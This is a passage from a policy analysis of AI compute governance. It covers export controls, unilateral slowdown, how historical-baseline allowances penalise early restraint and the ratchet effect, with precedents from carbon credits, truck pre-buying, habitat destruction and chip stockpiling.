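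The rule never took practical effect, because the Trump administration announced two days before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025 that it would not enforce it. A new rule formally ended it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule has no national caps. It requires licences for exports to five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore, and for chips in any data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Chips installed before the new rule are only partly protected, because they can come under it if their owner later starts providing that kind of access, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

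### Can the United States slow down first?

*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". His former AI adviser David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and said that every month counts. 80,000 Hours puts the lead at six and a half months across dozens of tests, and notes that Sacks himself pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales.

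The most detailed case for slowing alone comes from another article in ChinaTalk. The writer starts with an average Chinese lag of about seven months, based on model release dates, and adds two months because American companies often keep their best models internal for a while. The more important estimate is how far behind China would be without American models to learn from. Leading American companies have about sixteen times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, which the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates should give them a 13-month lead. The actual lead is about half that, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation.

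If Chinese companies depend this much on following American ones, they will probably slow down when the American companies do. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have six months' less progress to copy, and the gap between them might hardly change. ChinaTalk notes that holding models back would delay only the release of American capabilities, not their development.

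Restricting compute would take away only part of the United States' real lead. If a sixteenfold compute advantage gives a 13-month lead, and each doubling adds equally to it, then halving American companies' compute would shorten that lead by a little over three months. This estimate is based on past progress. If AI has begun to speed up its own development, as Amodei believes, a three-month lead could matter more than it used to.

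Stopping distillation is also somewhat in tension with slowing down. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects copiers to find ways around them. As such defences improve, the American lead should grow, but delaying the release of American models would do less to hold China back, because Chinese developers would already be copying less from them.

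In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) puts coordination among democracies before coordination with China, but says the steps need not happen strictly in order. He wants to keep export controls while the United States and China talk, and in his November essay he rejected a pause because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so a unilateral slowdown can't be enough. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

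There is little evidence on how Beijing would respond to a real pause. China's commerce ministry reacted with hostility to Amodei's September essay, which also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Both were responding to a company's proposal to slow down while keeping China short of chips. Beijing might respond differently to a government that had already stopped its own companies.

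Most of this debate is about who has the better models. But a later treaty could also divide compute according to past use, and the American share would then depend on how the United States had slowed down. If it added no chips for a year while every other country's stock grew 3.3 times, the American share in the example with 100 units would fall from 72 to 44 per cent and China's would rise from 10 to 20. If American companies kept buying chips and slowed down only their research, the slowdown wouldn't reduce the American share under a baseline that counted chips.

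Before slowing down, the United States could announce that it would accept only a reference date from before the slowdown. China would have a strong reason to ask for a later date, since the extra year doubles its share in this example. Hughes avoided this problem in 1921 by offering to stop building as part of the deal, while the unfinished ships still counted towards American strength.

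## When a baseline makes early restraint costly

A company deciding whether to hold back this year can estimate how much allowance it would lose under a later limit. The expected loss depends on how the law would divide allowances, how likely it is to pass, how long it would last and what an allowance would be worth.

### What one more unit of use earns

Under historical allocation, company *i* receives

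*aᵢ* = *K* × *xᵢ* ÷ *X*

where *K* is the cap, *xᵢ* is the company's use in the reference period and *X* is the use of all companies together. If the company had used one more unit, its yearly allowance would have been larger by about

*K* ÷ *X* − *K* × *xᵢ* ÷ *X*² = *K*(*X* − *xᵢ*) ÷ *X*²

The subtraction is there because the extra unit also increases the total, so each unit the company already had earns slightly less.

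In the three-company example, A used 60 of the 240 units in year 2, and the cap was 180. If A had used one more unit, its allowance would have been 0.56 units larger in every year of the cap. The extra use would have added 0.75 units, and the larger total would have subtracted 0.19. Its rivals' allowances would have shrunk by the same 0.56 units combined, with most of the loss falling on B.

| Method | A | B | C |
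|---|---|---|---|
| Historical allocation on year 2 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Equal cut of a quarter from year 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Benchmark allocation by service | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal shares or an auction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The equal cut and historical allocation gave these companies identical allowances, but the equal cut gives them a stronger reason to use more compute beforehand. Under historical allocation with a fixed cap, a company that uses more compute also raises the industry total against which its share is measured, so it gains less from each extra unit, and the biggest company gains least. If lawmakers instead set the cap at three quarters of the industry's use in year 2, that effect disappears, and historical allocation also gives a company 0.75 units of allowance for each extra unit it uses that year.

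If all three companies raise their use by a tenth to improve their baselines, their shares stay the same. They still get 45, 105 and 30 units, so they have paid for the extra research without gaining any allowance. But if only B and C do it, A's allowance falls to 41.9 units.

The zeros for the benchmark apply only to research compute. ICAP, a forum for governments that run carbon markets, notes that benchmarks reward early movers because they remove the link between a company's past emissions and its allowance. Benchmarks tie the allowance to output instead. At a benchmark of 1.8, each extra unit of service delivered to customers earns 1.8 units of research allowance, or 0.9 for A if the regulator scales all allowances down to fit the cap, so a company might give its service away to get more allowance.

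### Adding the chance of a law

Let *q* be the probability that the limit comes and takes this year as its reference period, *T* the number of years it lasts, and *v* the value of an allowance for one unit for one year. One more unit used this year is then worth

*q* × *T* × *v* × *K*(*X* − *xᵢ*) ÷ *X*²

With a probability of 30 per cent and a duration of three years, A gains 0.3 × 3 × 0.56, or about 0.51 of an allowance's value, for each extra unit. Discounting at 10 per cent a year would lower this to 0.42. The 30 per cent is the probability that the law passes and uses this year's figures, as when a law is 60 per cent likely to pass and, if it does, has an even chance of using them.

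At the earlier auction price of €6 million per allowance, 0.51 allowances are worth about €3 million. A would therefore run an experiment that loses €2 million before counting this gain. If A's use responds to the gain as it did to the auction price, A will use eight or nine more units this year than it otherwise would.

The value of *v* for a real developer is hard to estimate. Chips without a research allowance can still serve customers, so an allowance is worth only the difference between the value of using them for research and the value of serving customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) infers that this difference is positive for Anthropic. In its registration statement, the company describes itself as "first and foremost a research lab" and says that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity. Anthropic therefore seems to turn away paying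 customers to keep compute for research.

The value of an allowance also depends on whether companies can sell it. If they can, even a company that doesn't want to do more research loses money when its baseline is low, because it has fewer allowances to sell. If they can't, allowances beyond what a company plans to use are worth nothing to it. A company that intends to stay small would then lose little from a low baseline, provided it still got the amount it planned to use. Company A would get less than that, because it chose to use 60 units and would receive 45.

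### When restraint is still worthwhile

Suppose the unit a company gives up would have earned it a profit of *m*, and holding back is worth *R* to the company, counting its own view of the danger, its reputation and anything else it cares about. Without a baseline, the company holds back when *R* is greater than *m*. With one, it holds back only when

*R* > *m* + *q* × *T* × *v* × *K*(*X* − *xᵢ*) ÷ *X*²

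A cautious company drops its least useful work first. For that work, *m* is close to zero, and the company's main loss from restraint can come from the baseline.

The formula is for a single unit, but A gave up 40. If A had stayed at 100 in year 2 while B and C grew as they did, total use would have been 280 and A's allowance would have been 64.3 units instead of 45, a difference of 19.3 units a year. With the same probability, duration and price, A's restraint costs it about €104 million in expected allowances, or €2.6 million for each unit it gave up.

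The cost of early restraint rises as the law becomes more likely, and at 60 per cent it would be twice as high. So the baseline discourages restraint most when legislators are most serious about passing the law. The cost disappears once the reference period has ended, because nothing the company does afterwards can change its baseline. A long debate in which nobody knows the reference period therefore discourages early restraint especially strongly.

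Sterner and Muller (2008) warn in *Output and abatement effects of allocation readjustment in permit trade* that if governments allocate by past use in fisheries, forestry and pollution, companies in other fields will learn to increase their use before their own rules arrive. Rolfe, Michaelowa and Dutschke (1999) recommended in *Is Credit for Early Action Credible Early Action?* that governments announce policies to remove existing disincentives to early action.

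### The ratchet effect

The incentive described so far comes from a single baseline. When a regulator sets new targets every year, a company also has to consider how this year's performance will affect next year's target.

Economists first noticed the problem in Soviet planning. As Bhaskar recounts in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, planners raised a factory's later targets if it met or exceeded its current one, which gave the manager a reason not to do too well. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) modelled an enterprise that weighs a higher reward today against more ambitious targets later.

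A simple version shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a company earns a bonus *b* for each unit by which it beats its target, and each year the regulator raises the target by a fraction *λ* of the amount by which the company beat it. One extra unit this year raises next year's target by *λ*, the following year's by *λ*(1 − *λ*), and so on. With an interest rate of *r*, the company keeps only

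*b* × *r* ÷ (*r* + *λ*)

after subtracting the bonuses it loses later. If the interest rate is 10 per cent and the regulator raises the target by half the excess, the company keeps a sixth of the bonus.

This company at least knows how its target will move. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983; journal version 1985) considers a planner who makes no promises about future terms. The model has two periods and a firm that is either efficient or inefficient. The planner sees the firm's output but not its costs. If an efficient firm produces a lot in the first period, the planner learns its type and offers terms in the second period that leave it no profit. If the efficient firm produces only as much as an inefficient one would, it gives up some profit now but may keep some later.

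Suppose an efficient firm would lose €10 million this year by hiding its ability, but gain €12 million next year. At 10 per cent interest, the later gain is worth €10.9 million today, so the firm hides its ability. The planner can make hiding more expensive by offering a larger first-period bonus, because the firm then gives up more money by producing little. In some cases the planner does best by setting first-period terms so demanding that an inefficient firm shuts down, because an efficient firm would then have to produce nothing to appear inefficient. An AI regulator that used this approach would drive out weaker developers in order to learn a good deal about the strongest ones.

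Freixas and colleagues show that the planner would always do at least as well by committing to future terms in advance. They suggest several reasons why planners don't. A promise may not be credible, a successor may ignore it, long plans take a lot of work to write, and new information may arrive. They mention that the same problem arises in pollution control.

For AI, the performance might be how well a company copes with a safety rule. A company that found Amodei's 60-day waiting period easy would have reason to make it look hard, because the government could extend it. A company that had already waited 60 days voluntarily would have shown that it could wait that long.

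The evidence for the ratchet effect is mixed. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) ran an experiment in which firms could respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. Workers held back substantially when they had no alternative employer, but competition between employers or between workers nearly eliminated the effect. *The Ratchet Effect* reports on nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, in which managers' targets rose after good performance. But the managers found the next target easier, particularly where long-term commitments were more credible. Their prospects had presumably improved by more than their targets had risen.

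An AI developer has fewer alternatives than a worker in a competitive market. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that governments make access to large amounts of compute conditional on compliance. A regulator with that power could demand more at every renewal. A developer that could move abroad would have some protection, and Bornstein and Bedi expect companies to relocate if they have to pay for all their allowances. But competition between governments to attract AI companies would probably also weaken the original rules.

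### Baselines that are updated repeatedly

A government can also update the baseline itself, by basing each new round of free allowances on recent use. Suppose the regulator gives each company free allowances equal to a fraction *α* of what it used last year, and auctions the rest of the cap. In Sterner and Muller's model, the net cost of using one more unit this year is then

*p₁* − *α* × *p₂* ÷ (1 + *r*)

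where *p₁* and *p₂* are the prices of an allowance this year and next. If both are €6 million, *α* is three quarters and the interest rate is 10 per cent, the net cost is €1.9 million. A company that gives up a unit saves €6 million now but loses allowances worth €4.1 million in today's money. If it expects the price to reach €8.8 million next year, it saves nothing by holding back.

Sterner and Muller assume that no company can affect the price and that nobody can save allowances for later. Under a strict cap, companies can't all use more, so they bid up the price. *Allocation, Incentives and Distortions* (Neuhoff, Keats Martínez and Sato, 2006) describes the same effect in the EU carbon market, citing Böhringer and Lange (2005). In the example, the price would have to rise to about €18.9 million and stay there before the net cost of a unit was again €6 million. Total use would stay within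 the cap, but a newcomer would pay the high price for every unit in its first year and have to wait for the free allowances that come with past use.

Before the law takes effect, no cap limits the industry's total use, so companies competing for a first baseline can increase that total. Under a strict cap, the same incentive mainly raises the price. The period before the cap is therefore more worrying for a safety law.

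In Sterner and Muller's model, updating allowances based on past emissions weakens the incentive to clean up, while updating them based on past output leaves that incentive intact but encourages extra production. Neuhoff and colleagues simulated British power stations at a fixed carbon price of €20 a tonne. When every station received 0.35 tonnes of allowances for each megawatt-hour it had generated, emissions were almost the same as under an auction. When coal stations received 0.75 tonnes and gas stations 0.35, emissions were significantly higher, because burning coal now earned more allowances.

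The EU adjusts allowances only for changes of more than 15 per cent. If an AI regulator copied this rule, a company that cut its compute use by 10 per cent would keep its whole allowance and could sell the unused part, while one that cut by 20 per cent would eventually lose allowances.

Governments could avoid all this by choosing a baseline and never changing it, but Neuhoff and colleagues doubt that they would keep a promise to do so. The European Commission and several governments had said that current behaviour would not count in later rounds, but it was still hard to imagine a government in 2011 giving free allowances to a power station that had closed in 2003. Updating the baseline was also tempting because it would make emissions cheaper for a country's own companies while raising the allowance price for everyone else in the market.

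### Reasons to hold back anyway

Companies do sometimes cut pollution before a law requires it. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, argue that voluntary restraint can prevent a law, because the public has to spend time and money to get one passed. Suppose a law would be worth €100 million to the public and campaigning for it would cost €30 million. If companies voluntarily provide €75 million of the benefit, the law would add only €25 million, which is less than the campaign would cost. The companies then avoid the last and probably most expensive part of what the law would have required. Maxwell and colleagues also found that American firms released fewer toxic chemicals where membership of conservation groups had grown, which they used as a measure of the threat of regulation.

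Restraint of this kind lowers *q* in the formula. Suppose A's cut from 100 units to 60 reduces the chance of a law from 30 to 20 per cent. A would still have a smaller allowance if the law came anyway, and the expected loss from that is about €69 million. The lower chance of a law therefore justifies the cut only if the law would otherwise have cost A more than about €690 million. B gets the same reduction in risk without giving up anything, and if the law does come, B's allowance is 105 units instead of 90. With several rivals, each has a reason to leave the restraint to another.

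This theory assumes that companies don't want the law. OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for limits that would also bind their competitors, and if a company means it, calming the public would be a disadvantage of restraint. The theory also assumes a credible threat of a strict law. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, points out that voluntary agreements may be weak tools that governments use when opposition makes stronger ones impossible. Six AI and chip companies have committed to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Because the American president opposes a slowdown, Lyon's explanation for these commitments seems at least as plausible as an attempt to prevent a strict law.

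A company may also adopt restraints early to show the regulator that a standard is feasible. In the ratchet model, an efficient firm hides its ability because revealing it brings harder terms for that firm. If the regulator applies those terms to the whole industry, the firm can gain by revealing its ability. Suppose a programme of safety tests costs company A €20 million and its rival B €50 million. If A runs the tests voluntarily and the regulator then makes them compulsory, B has to spend €50 million while A has no new costs. Innes and Sam (2008) include this among the motives for voluntary pollution cuts, citing earlier work on standards that "raise rivals' costs". They also list avoiding liability, boycotts and frequent inspections.

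A can raise its rivals' costs by setting an example with a safeguard that everyone must then adopt. But this strategy fails if A sets an example with a smaller compute budget and the law then gives allowances in proportion to past use, because A's restraint would lower its own allowance and raise B's.

### How well the assumptions fit AI

Most of the pollution models describe many firms making small adjustments. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. The largest developers would therefore noticeably dilute their own shares by using more, which weakens their incentive to inflate a baseline. They could also influence the price of allowances, so the price-based formulas are only a rough guide. The date of a single run can also change a company's baseline a lot. If A had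 delayed a 20-unit run by perhaps a month, from December of year 2 to January, its use for year 2 would have fallen to 40 units and its allowance from 45 units to 32.7.

The models also assume that the regulator can see what each company uses, but this is hard to check for AI. A company could raise its baseline by reporting some customer work as research, which would cost it much less than running useless experiments. Poor records might therefore reduce wasteful use, but they would put honest companies at a further disadvantage. They also make the ratchet effect worse, because a developer can lower a model's test score by giving the model less time to work, whereas an efficient Soviet factory had to give up real output to look inefficient.

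The doubts about government promises also apply to AI. Companies' shares of compute change quickly, so an old baseline would soon be out of date, and governments would be under pressure to update it. The American chip caps ended quickly, so a developer would be unwise to hold back just because an official promises that this year's compute won't count toward the baseline.

The profit a company gives up, *m*, depends partly on the value of a lead. If a few months' lead is worth billions, most developers will race whatever the baseline. The baseline matters more when restraint means giving up little profit. A company might readily postpone one pre-training run by six weeks if, as Lifland estimates, this delayed its progress by only a few days, but not if the postponement moved the run out of the reference period and cut the company's allowance by a quarter for years.

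## Evidence of behaviour changing before a baseline is fixed

A company that expects a rule can inflate its baseline by using more of whatever the rule will count, so that it later gets a larger allowance. It can also buy or build something before the rule applies, or keep a product just small enough to avoid a duty. The incentive formula for past use describes only baseline inflation.

Strategic behaviour before a baseline is fixed is easy to confuse with ordinary business. A factory that makes more in the reference years may just have more customers. The most convincing studies therefore compare the same plant when it had an incentive to inflate its baseline and when it did not, or compare owners who faced different risks of regulation in the same years.

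### Refrigerant plants that sold credits for waste gas

Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, companies in developing countries could earn credits for cutting emissions and sell the credits to rich countries, which counted them towards their own limits. Some of the biggest sellers were chemical plants that made the refrigerant HCFC-22. Making HCFC-22 also creates HFC-23, a waste gas that strongly warms the climate. Plants earned credits for destroying this gas, on the assumption that they would otherwise have released it.

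The Clean Development Mechanism counted a tonne of HFC-23, a waste gas, as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, plants could destroy the gas for less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while credits peaked at more than €24 in 2008. At that peak, destroying a tonne of HFC-23 earned about €280,000 and cost less than €12,000. Nineteen HFC-23 projects earned more than 540 million credits, around a third of all the credits in the scheme.

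Suppose a plant makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year and, as waste, 2 per cent as much HFC-23. If it runs the process less carefully and the waste rises to 3 per cent, it has another 100 tonnes to destroy. If the rules credit the extra waste, the plant earns another 1.17 million credits, worth €11.7 million at €10 each.

*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) used data from the registered projects to test whether plants behaved like this. Plants made significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it than in periods when they could. Their total HCFC-22 output also seemed to depend mainly on the crediting rules. The campaign group EIA (2010) reported that several plants produced exactly the amount eligible for credits year after year, although their output had been lower or more variable before. Ordinary demand for refrigerant would be unlikely to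 produce that pattern.

Schneider had no outside group of plants for comparison, and he concluded only that the claimed reductions "may partly not be real". The World Bank, which had invested in these credits, defended the crediting method. Carbon Market Watch (2011), another campaign group, reported that the mechanism's board suspended the method in 2010. Schneider proposed replacing each plant's own waste figures with an ambitious common benchmark.

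Most of this happened after the scheme had begun, when extra waste earned extra credits directly. Carbon Pulse describes an analysis that also covered earlier years and found that some plants had increased production in 2001–2004, the period that set their baselines, as governments could do with HFCs under the Kigali formula. Some of the increase was probably not an attempt to raise baselines, because demand for refrigerants in China was growing quickly in those years. Those plants later got too many credits and others got too few, but the two errors may have roughly cancelled out, in which case they did little harm to the climate. Under a cap on AI compute, though, a correct total would not help a company whose share was too small because its rivals had inflated theirs.

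### Three projects in Russia

Three large Russian projects in a similar Kyoto scheme, Joint Implementation, earned credits for destroying HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride, an even stronger greenhouse gas. In 2011 they removed safeguards from their project documents and then produced more waste gas than ever before, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*. Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found this by tracking the plants' waste from 2008, when crediting began, to 2013, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*.

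Higher demand is a poor explanation here, because at least two plants made more waste gas without a corresponding increase in their main products, according to Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015). Still, the evidence comes from three projects and is based on timing. The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’* reports that Kollmuss said researchers "can not prove the fraud" and that a Russian specialist disputed the finding.

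Weak oversight probably made this easier. Every credit came out of Russia's own Kyoto allowance, which would normally give a government a reason to check the claims. But Russia had far more allowances than it needed, so it had little to lose from false credits. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) judged in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* that about three quarters of the whole scheme's credits were unlikely to represent additional emission reductions.

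### Trucks bought before a new engine standard

In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set much stricter limits on soot and nitrogen oxides from new heavy diesel engines, starting with model year 2007. The EPA expected the limits to add $3,230 to the price of a truck, while manufacturers and industry analysts expected $7,000 to $10,000. Trucking companies could avoid the increase by buying early. *To pre-buy or not* (2005), an article in the trade magazine FleetOwner, warned that a rush of early purchases followed by a slump could threaten the manufacturers' survival.

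Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, modelled monthly US sales of the heaviest trucks from 1991 to 2015, using economic output, the oil price, the year and the month. They then compared actual sales with the model's predictions around the start of the standard. In the seven months before it, companies bought about 4,450 more trucks a month than predicted, nearly a third of average sales. In the seven months after, they bought about 5,200 fewer a month than predicted. The two figures are statistically indistinguishable in size, so companies seem to have bought the same trucks sooner.

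In the published version of their paper, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2018) estimate that 31,164 trucks were bought early, causing up to $118 million in environmental damage over their lives, or about $3,800 per truck. Early buying can also do some good, because new trucks displace the oldest and dirtiest ones.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Canada adopted the same standard at the same time and Mexico did so a year later, so neither country's sales could be used to estimate what American sales would have been without it. Oil prices were also changing fast. When Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins counted five months on each side instead of seven, the monthly increase fell to about 2,250, but with six months it rose to about 7,400.

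The date is also doubtful, because they start the standard in July 2007 while FleetOwner refers to a changeover in January. In March 2007, *2007 Truck Market* (Smith and Lockridge, 2007) reported that buyers had already moved purchases from 2007 to 2006 because of the new rules. If January is right, six of the seven months counted as "before" came after the changeover. Dealers had stocked up on trucks with the old engines, which may explain why sales stayed high into 2007. The published total is exactly seven times a monthly figure in the earlier version, so it probably uses the same dates.

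Other estimates are higher. Smith and Lockridge cite analysts who put early purchases at around 55,000 trucks. The car and truck dealers' association NADA cites a survey figure of 104,077, though dealers had an interest in stressing the disruption. Lam and Bausell (2007) found that, before the previous engine standard, production rose by 20 to 23 per cent in six months. The number of early purchases is uncertain, but it seems clear that companies hurried to buy trucks before the rules changed.

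### Timber cut before the woodpeckers came

The US Endangered Species Act bars landowners from damaging habitat where an endangered bird lives, but lets them cut down forest that would suit the bird if none live there yet. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, and in the 1980s and 1990s protecting one colony could cost an owner between $30,000 and $200,000 in lost timber. The safest course was to cut the pines before the trees were old enough to attract the birds. A guide for American home builders called this the "scorched earth" technique.

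In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2003) looked for this behaviour on 1,199 privately owned pine plots in North Carolina, which the US Forest Service had surveyed in 1984 and 1990. They counted the known woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot, since owners with more colonies nearby had more reason to expect restrictions. They also allowed for the trees' age, species and value, and for site quality.

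The estimated chance that an owner would cut a 50-year-old stand of trees was 44.1 per cent with no woodpecker colonies within 15 miles, and 50.9 per cent with 171 colonies, the average for the region with the most woodpeckers. The effect of colonies within 5 miles was not statistically significant, perhaps because some plots that close to colonies already had birds and their owners could not legally cut. Lueck and Michael estimate that early cutting removed about 5,000 to 15,000 acres of suitable forest, which might have held 25 to 76 colonies in ideal conditions.

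This comparison is better than the one for trucks, because owners faced different risks in the same years and under the same law. The owners' identities in the survey were confidential, so Lueck and Michael could not check whether owners near woodpeckers differed in other ways. They also could not tell whether the law reduced habitat overall, because it also stopped owners who already had birds from cutting. Zhang also found, in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, that owners close to woodpecker habitat were more inclined to cut.

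The government later softened the rules. In 1992 it roughly halved the acreage an owner had to protect, and from 1995 owners who protected their existing birds could get a promise of no further restrictions. *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, a draft paper by Lueck and Michael (2004), found little sign of early cutting in the 1990s. It used a different survey for those years, so the data may explain some of the change, but owners would be expected to hurry less when a rule costs them less.

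Owners can also react to a mere proposal. When North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands in 1999, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual annual amount within a few months, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite.

### Reference years that were already over

In November 1990 Congress capped sulphur dioxide emissions from American power stations and gave their owners tradable allowances. For most existing generating units, the U.S. Code sets the baseline at average annual fuel use in 1985, 1986 and 1987, as reported on forms filed with the Department of Energy. The last of those years ended almost three years before the law passed, so burning more coal in these units in late 1990 would not have gained their owners any allowances.

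From 2000, the law multiplied the baseline of many larger units by a common rate of 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat in the fuel:

allowance in tons = baseline × 1.2 ÷ 2,000

A unit that had burned fuel with 50 trillion Btu of heat a year therefore got allowances for 30,000 tons. Burning more fuel would have raised that number, but burning dirtier fuel would not have. Units that were already cleaner than the common rate in 1985 generally got allowances based on their own lower rate plus a margin, so they did not get full credit for being clean.

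Nobody has measured how much baseline inflation this choice of years prevented. Acid rain bills had been before Congress for most of the 1980s, so a power plant owner in 1985 could have suspected that past fuel use would eventually matter. But to inflate the baseline, the owner would have had to guess the right years and burn extra fuel to generate electricity that customers might not want.

Owners could still lobby over the formula. Units that had run at less than 60 per cent of capacity in the reference years had low baselines, and one of the second-phase provisions on govinfo gives some of them extra allowances. These equal half the difference between the unit's baseline and the fuel it would have used at 60 per cent of capacity, multiplied by the common rate. A unit with a baseline of 40 trillion Btu that would have used 60 trillion at 60 per cent gets another 6,000 tons a year. Compensating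 a plant for a few slow years looks fair, but the provision applies only to units whose 1985 emission rates fell within a certain range. Another provision covers only units that burned mostly lignite, a soft brown coal, in states that met certain conditions on a certain day in 1989.

The first phase of SO2 allowance trading alone covered 263 units at 110 plants (Stavins, *Lessons Learned from SO2 Allowance Trading*, 2005), so many owners could argue for special treatment. In *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy*, Joskow and Schmalensee compared the allowances owners received with those they would have received under a benchmark. They found clear signs that owners had sought favours, but concluded that the legislative process was more complex than simple models suggest.

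An AI regulator could also base allowances on past years, but it would find it harder to get comparable records. The power stations had reported their fuel use before anyone knew what the figures would be worth. If AI companies had to work out their past compute after a law was announced, they could classify ambiguous work in whichever way gave them the larger allowance.

### Chips bought ahead of export controls

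AI companies and their suppliers have already tried to act before rules take effect and to stay under regulatory thresholds, most clearly in the chip market. The evidence that they would inflate a compute baseline still comes from other industries. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the American chip caps based allowances on past compute use, so companies had no reason to inflate their use for those rules.

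Extra waste gas cost the refrigerant plants very little, whereas useless training runs take up expensive chips. A developer would therefore probably inflate its baseline less than those plants did, unless it could do so just by changing the figures it reports.

Export controls gave buyers a reason to order chips before the rules tightened. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the fastest AI chips, including Nvidia's A100. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers a modified version, the A800. In August 2023, the press reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had placed new orders worth about $5 billion, partly because they feared tighter controls. Only about $1 billion of that was for delivery that year. The tighter controls came in October and covered the A800, so many of the chips ordered for 2024 probably never arrived.

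The companies also had a commercial reason to buy, because all four were building chatbots after the success of ChatGPT. As with the trucks, it is hard to say how much they would have bought without the threat of a rule. Nvidia's production capacity limited how many chips they could buy before the deadline. The October 2023 rule originally gave exporters 30 days, but within a week the American government told Nvidia that the restrictions on its main AI chips applied immediately.

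The national chip caps came out in mid-January 2025, but the count ran from 1 January, so buyers could no longer stock up before it began. Anyone who had seen the leaked draft in December had a few weeks to do so.

Data-centre developers would have a similar reason to file applications before a moratorium if it exempted projects already in the planning system. The rush to drain wetlands is a worrying precedent, and filing an application costs much less than digging a ditch. A jump in applications would still be weak evidence of more building, because developers often apply for several sites when they intend to use one, and may do so even when no moratorium is expected. Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer halted new data centres with immediate effect in July 2019, which left developers no time to file first.

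### Chips and training runs just under a line

Nvidia's A800 is a clear example of a chip staying under a regulatory threshold. The 2022 controls applied to fast chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100's transfer rate was exactly 600, so Nvidia reduced it to 400 in the A800 and left the computing speed unchanged.

In 2023 the government dropped the data-exchange test and relied mainly on total processing performance, with a further limit on performance relative to chip size. One of the new thresholds was 2,400, and Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368. Nvidia had again cut the measured quantity and kept as much as it could of the rest. The H20 had about 15 per cent of the H100's processing performance but could read its memory faster than the H100 could, which matters a great deal for running finished models. In April 2025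 the government required a licence for the H20 too, citing its memory and data-exchange speeds.

Developers could keep training runs just below a regulatory threshold, for example by stopping just short of 10²⁵ FLOP to avoid the EU's extra duties. This would show up as unusually many models just below the threshold and unusually few just above it. If 12 models had used between 8 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP and only three had used between 10²⁵ and 1.25 × 10²⁵, that would be suspicious, because both ranges cover the same proportional increase in compute.

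Outsiders would struggle to see this pattern. Many developers keep their training compute secret, and two reasonable methods of estimating it can differ by 20 per cent, which is almost the width of those ranges. Developers have to notify the European Commission about models above the threshold, but the Commission would have to ask for the compute figure for a model just below it. A small group of models below the threshold could also have an innocent cause, such as a shortage of chips in China.

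The leading developers are unlikely to limit a model's training compute just to stay below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A smaller company might do so if its model is close to the threshold, and a company modifying another's model might limit its compute to stay below a third of the original model's. Kumar and Manning's forecasts do not allow for this, because they extrapolate from years before the threshold applied to anyone. If some developers now stay below it on purpose, fewer models will cross it than forecast.

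### Training data made before a pause

One proposal from AI Futures Project is a temporary pause in which companies must use all their compute to serve outside customers. The group warns that companies "might frontload data generation", meaning they could use their models to produce training data before the pause and keep it until training is legal again. It presents this as a weakness of its own proposal and gives no example of a company doing it.

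Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and normally uses 50 for customers and 50 for research. It learns that a six-month pause on research will begin in six months. Until then, it takes 20 units away from customers and uses them to generate data, storing 120 unit-months of work. The pause prevents 300 unit-months of research, so the stored data makes up for two fifths of the loss if it is as useful as the research it replaces. The company loses some revenue before the pause but can serve more customers than usual during it.

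Moving compute from training to data generation would gain the company much less, because the company would have to postpone training it could have finished before the pause. Stored data may also lose value if people find better methods in the meantime. AI Futures Project expects researchers to keep finding ways to run models more efficiently during a pause.

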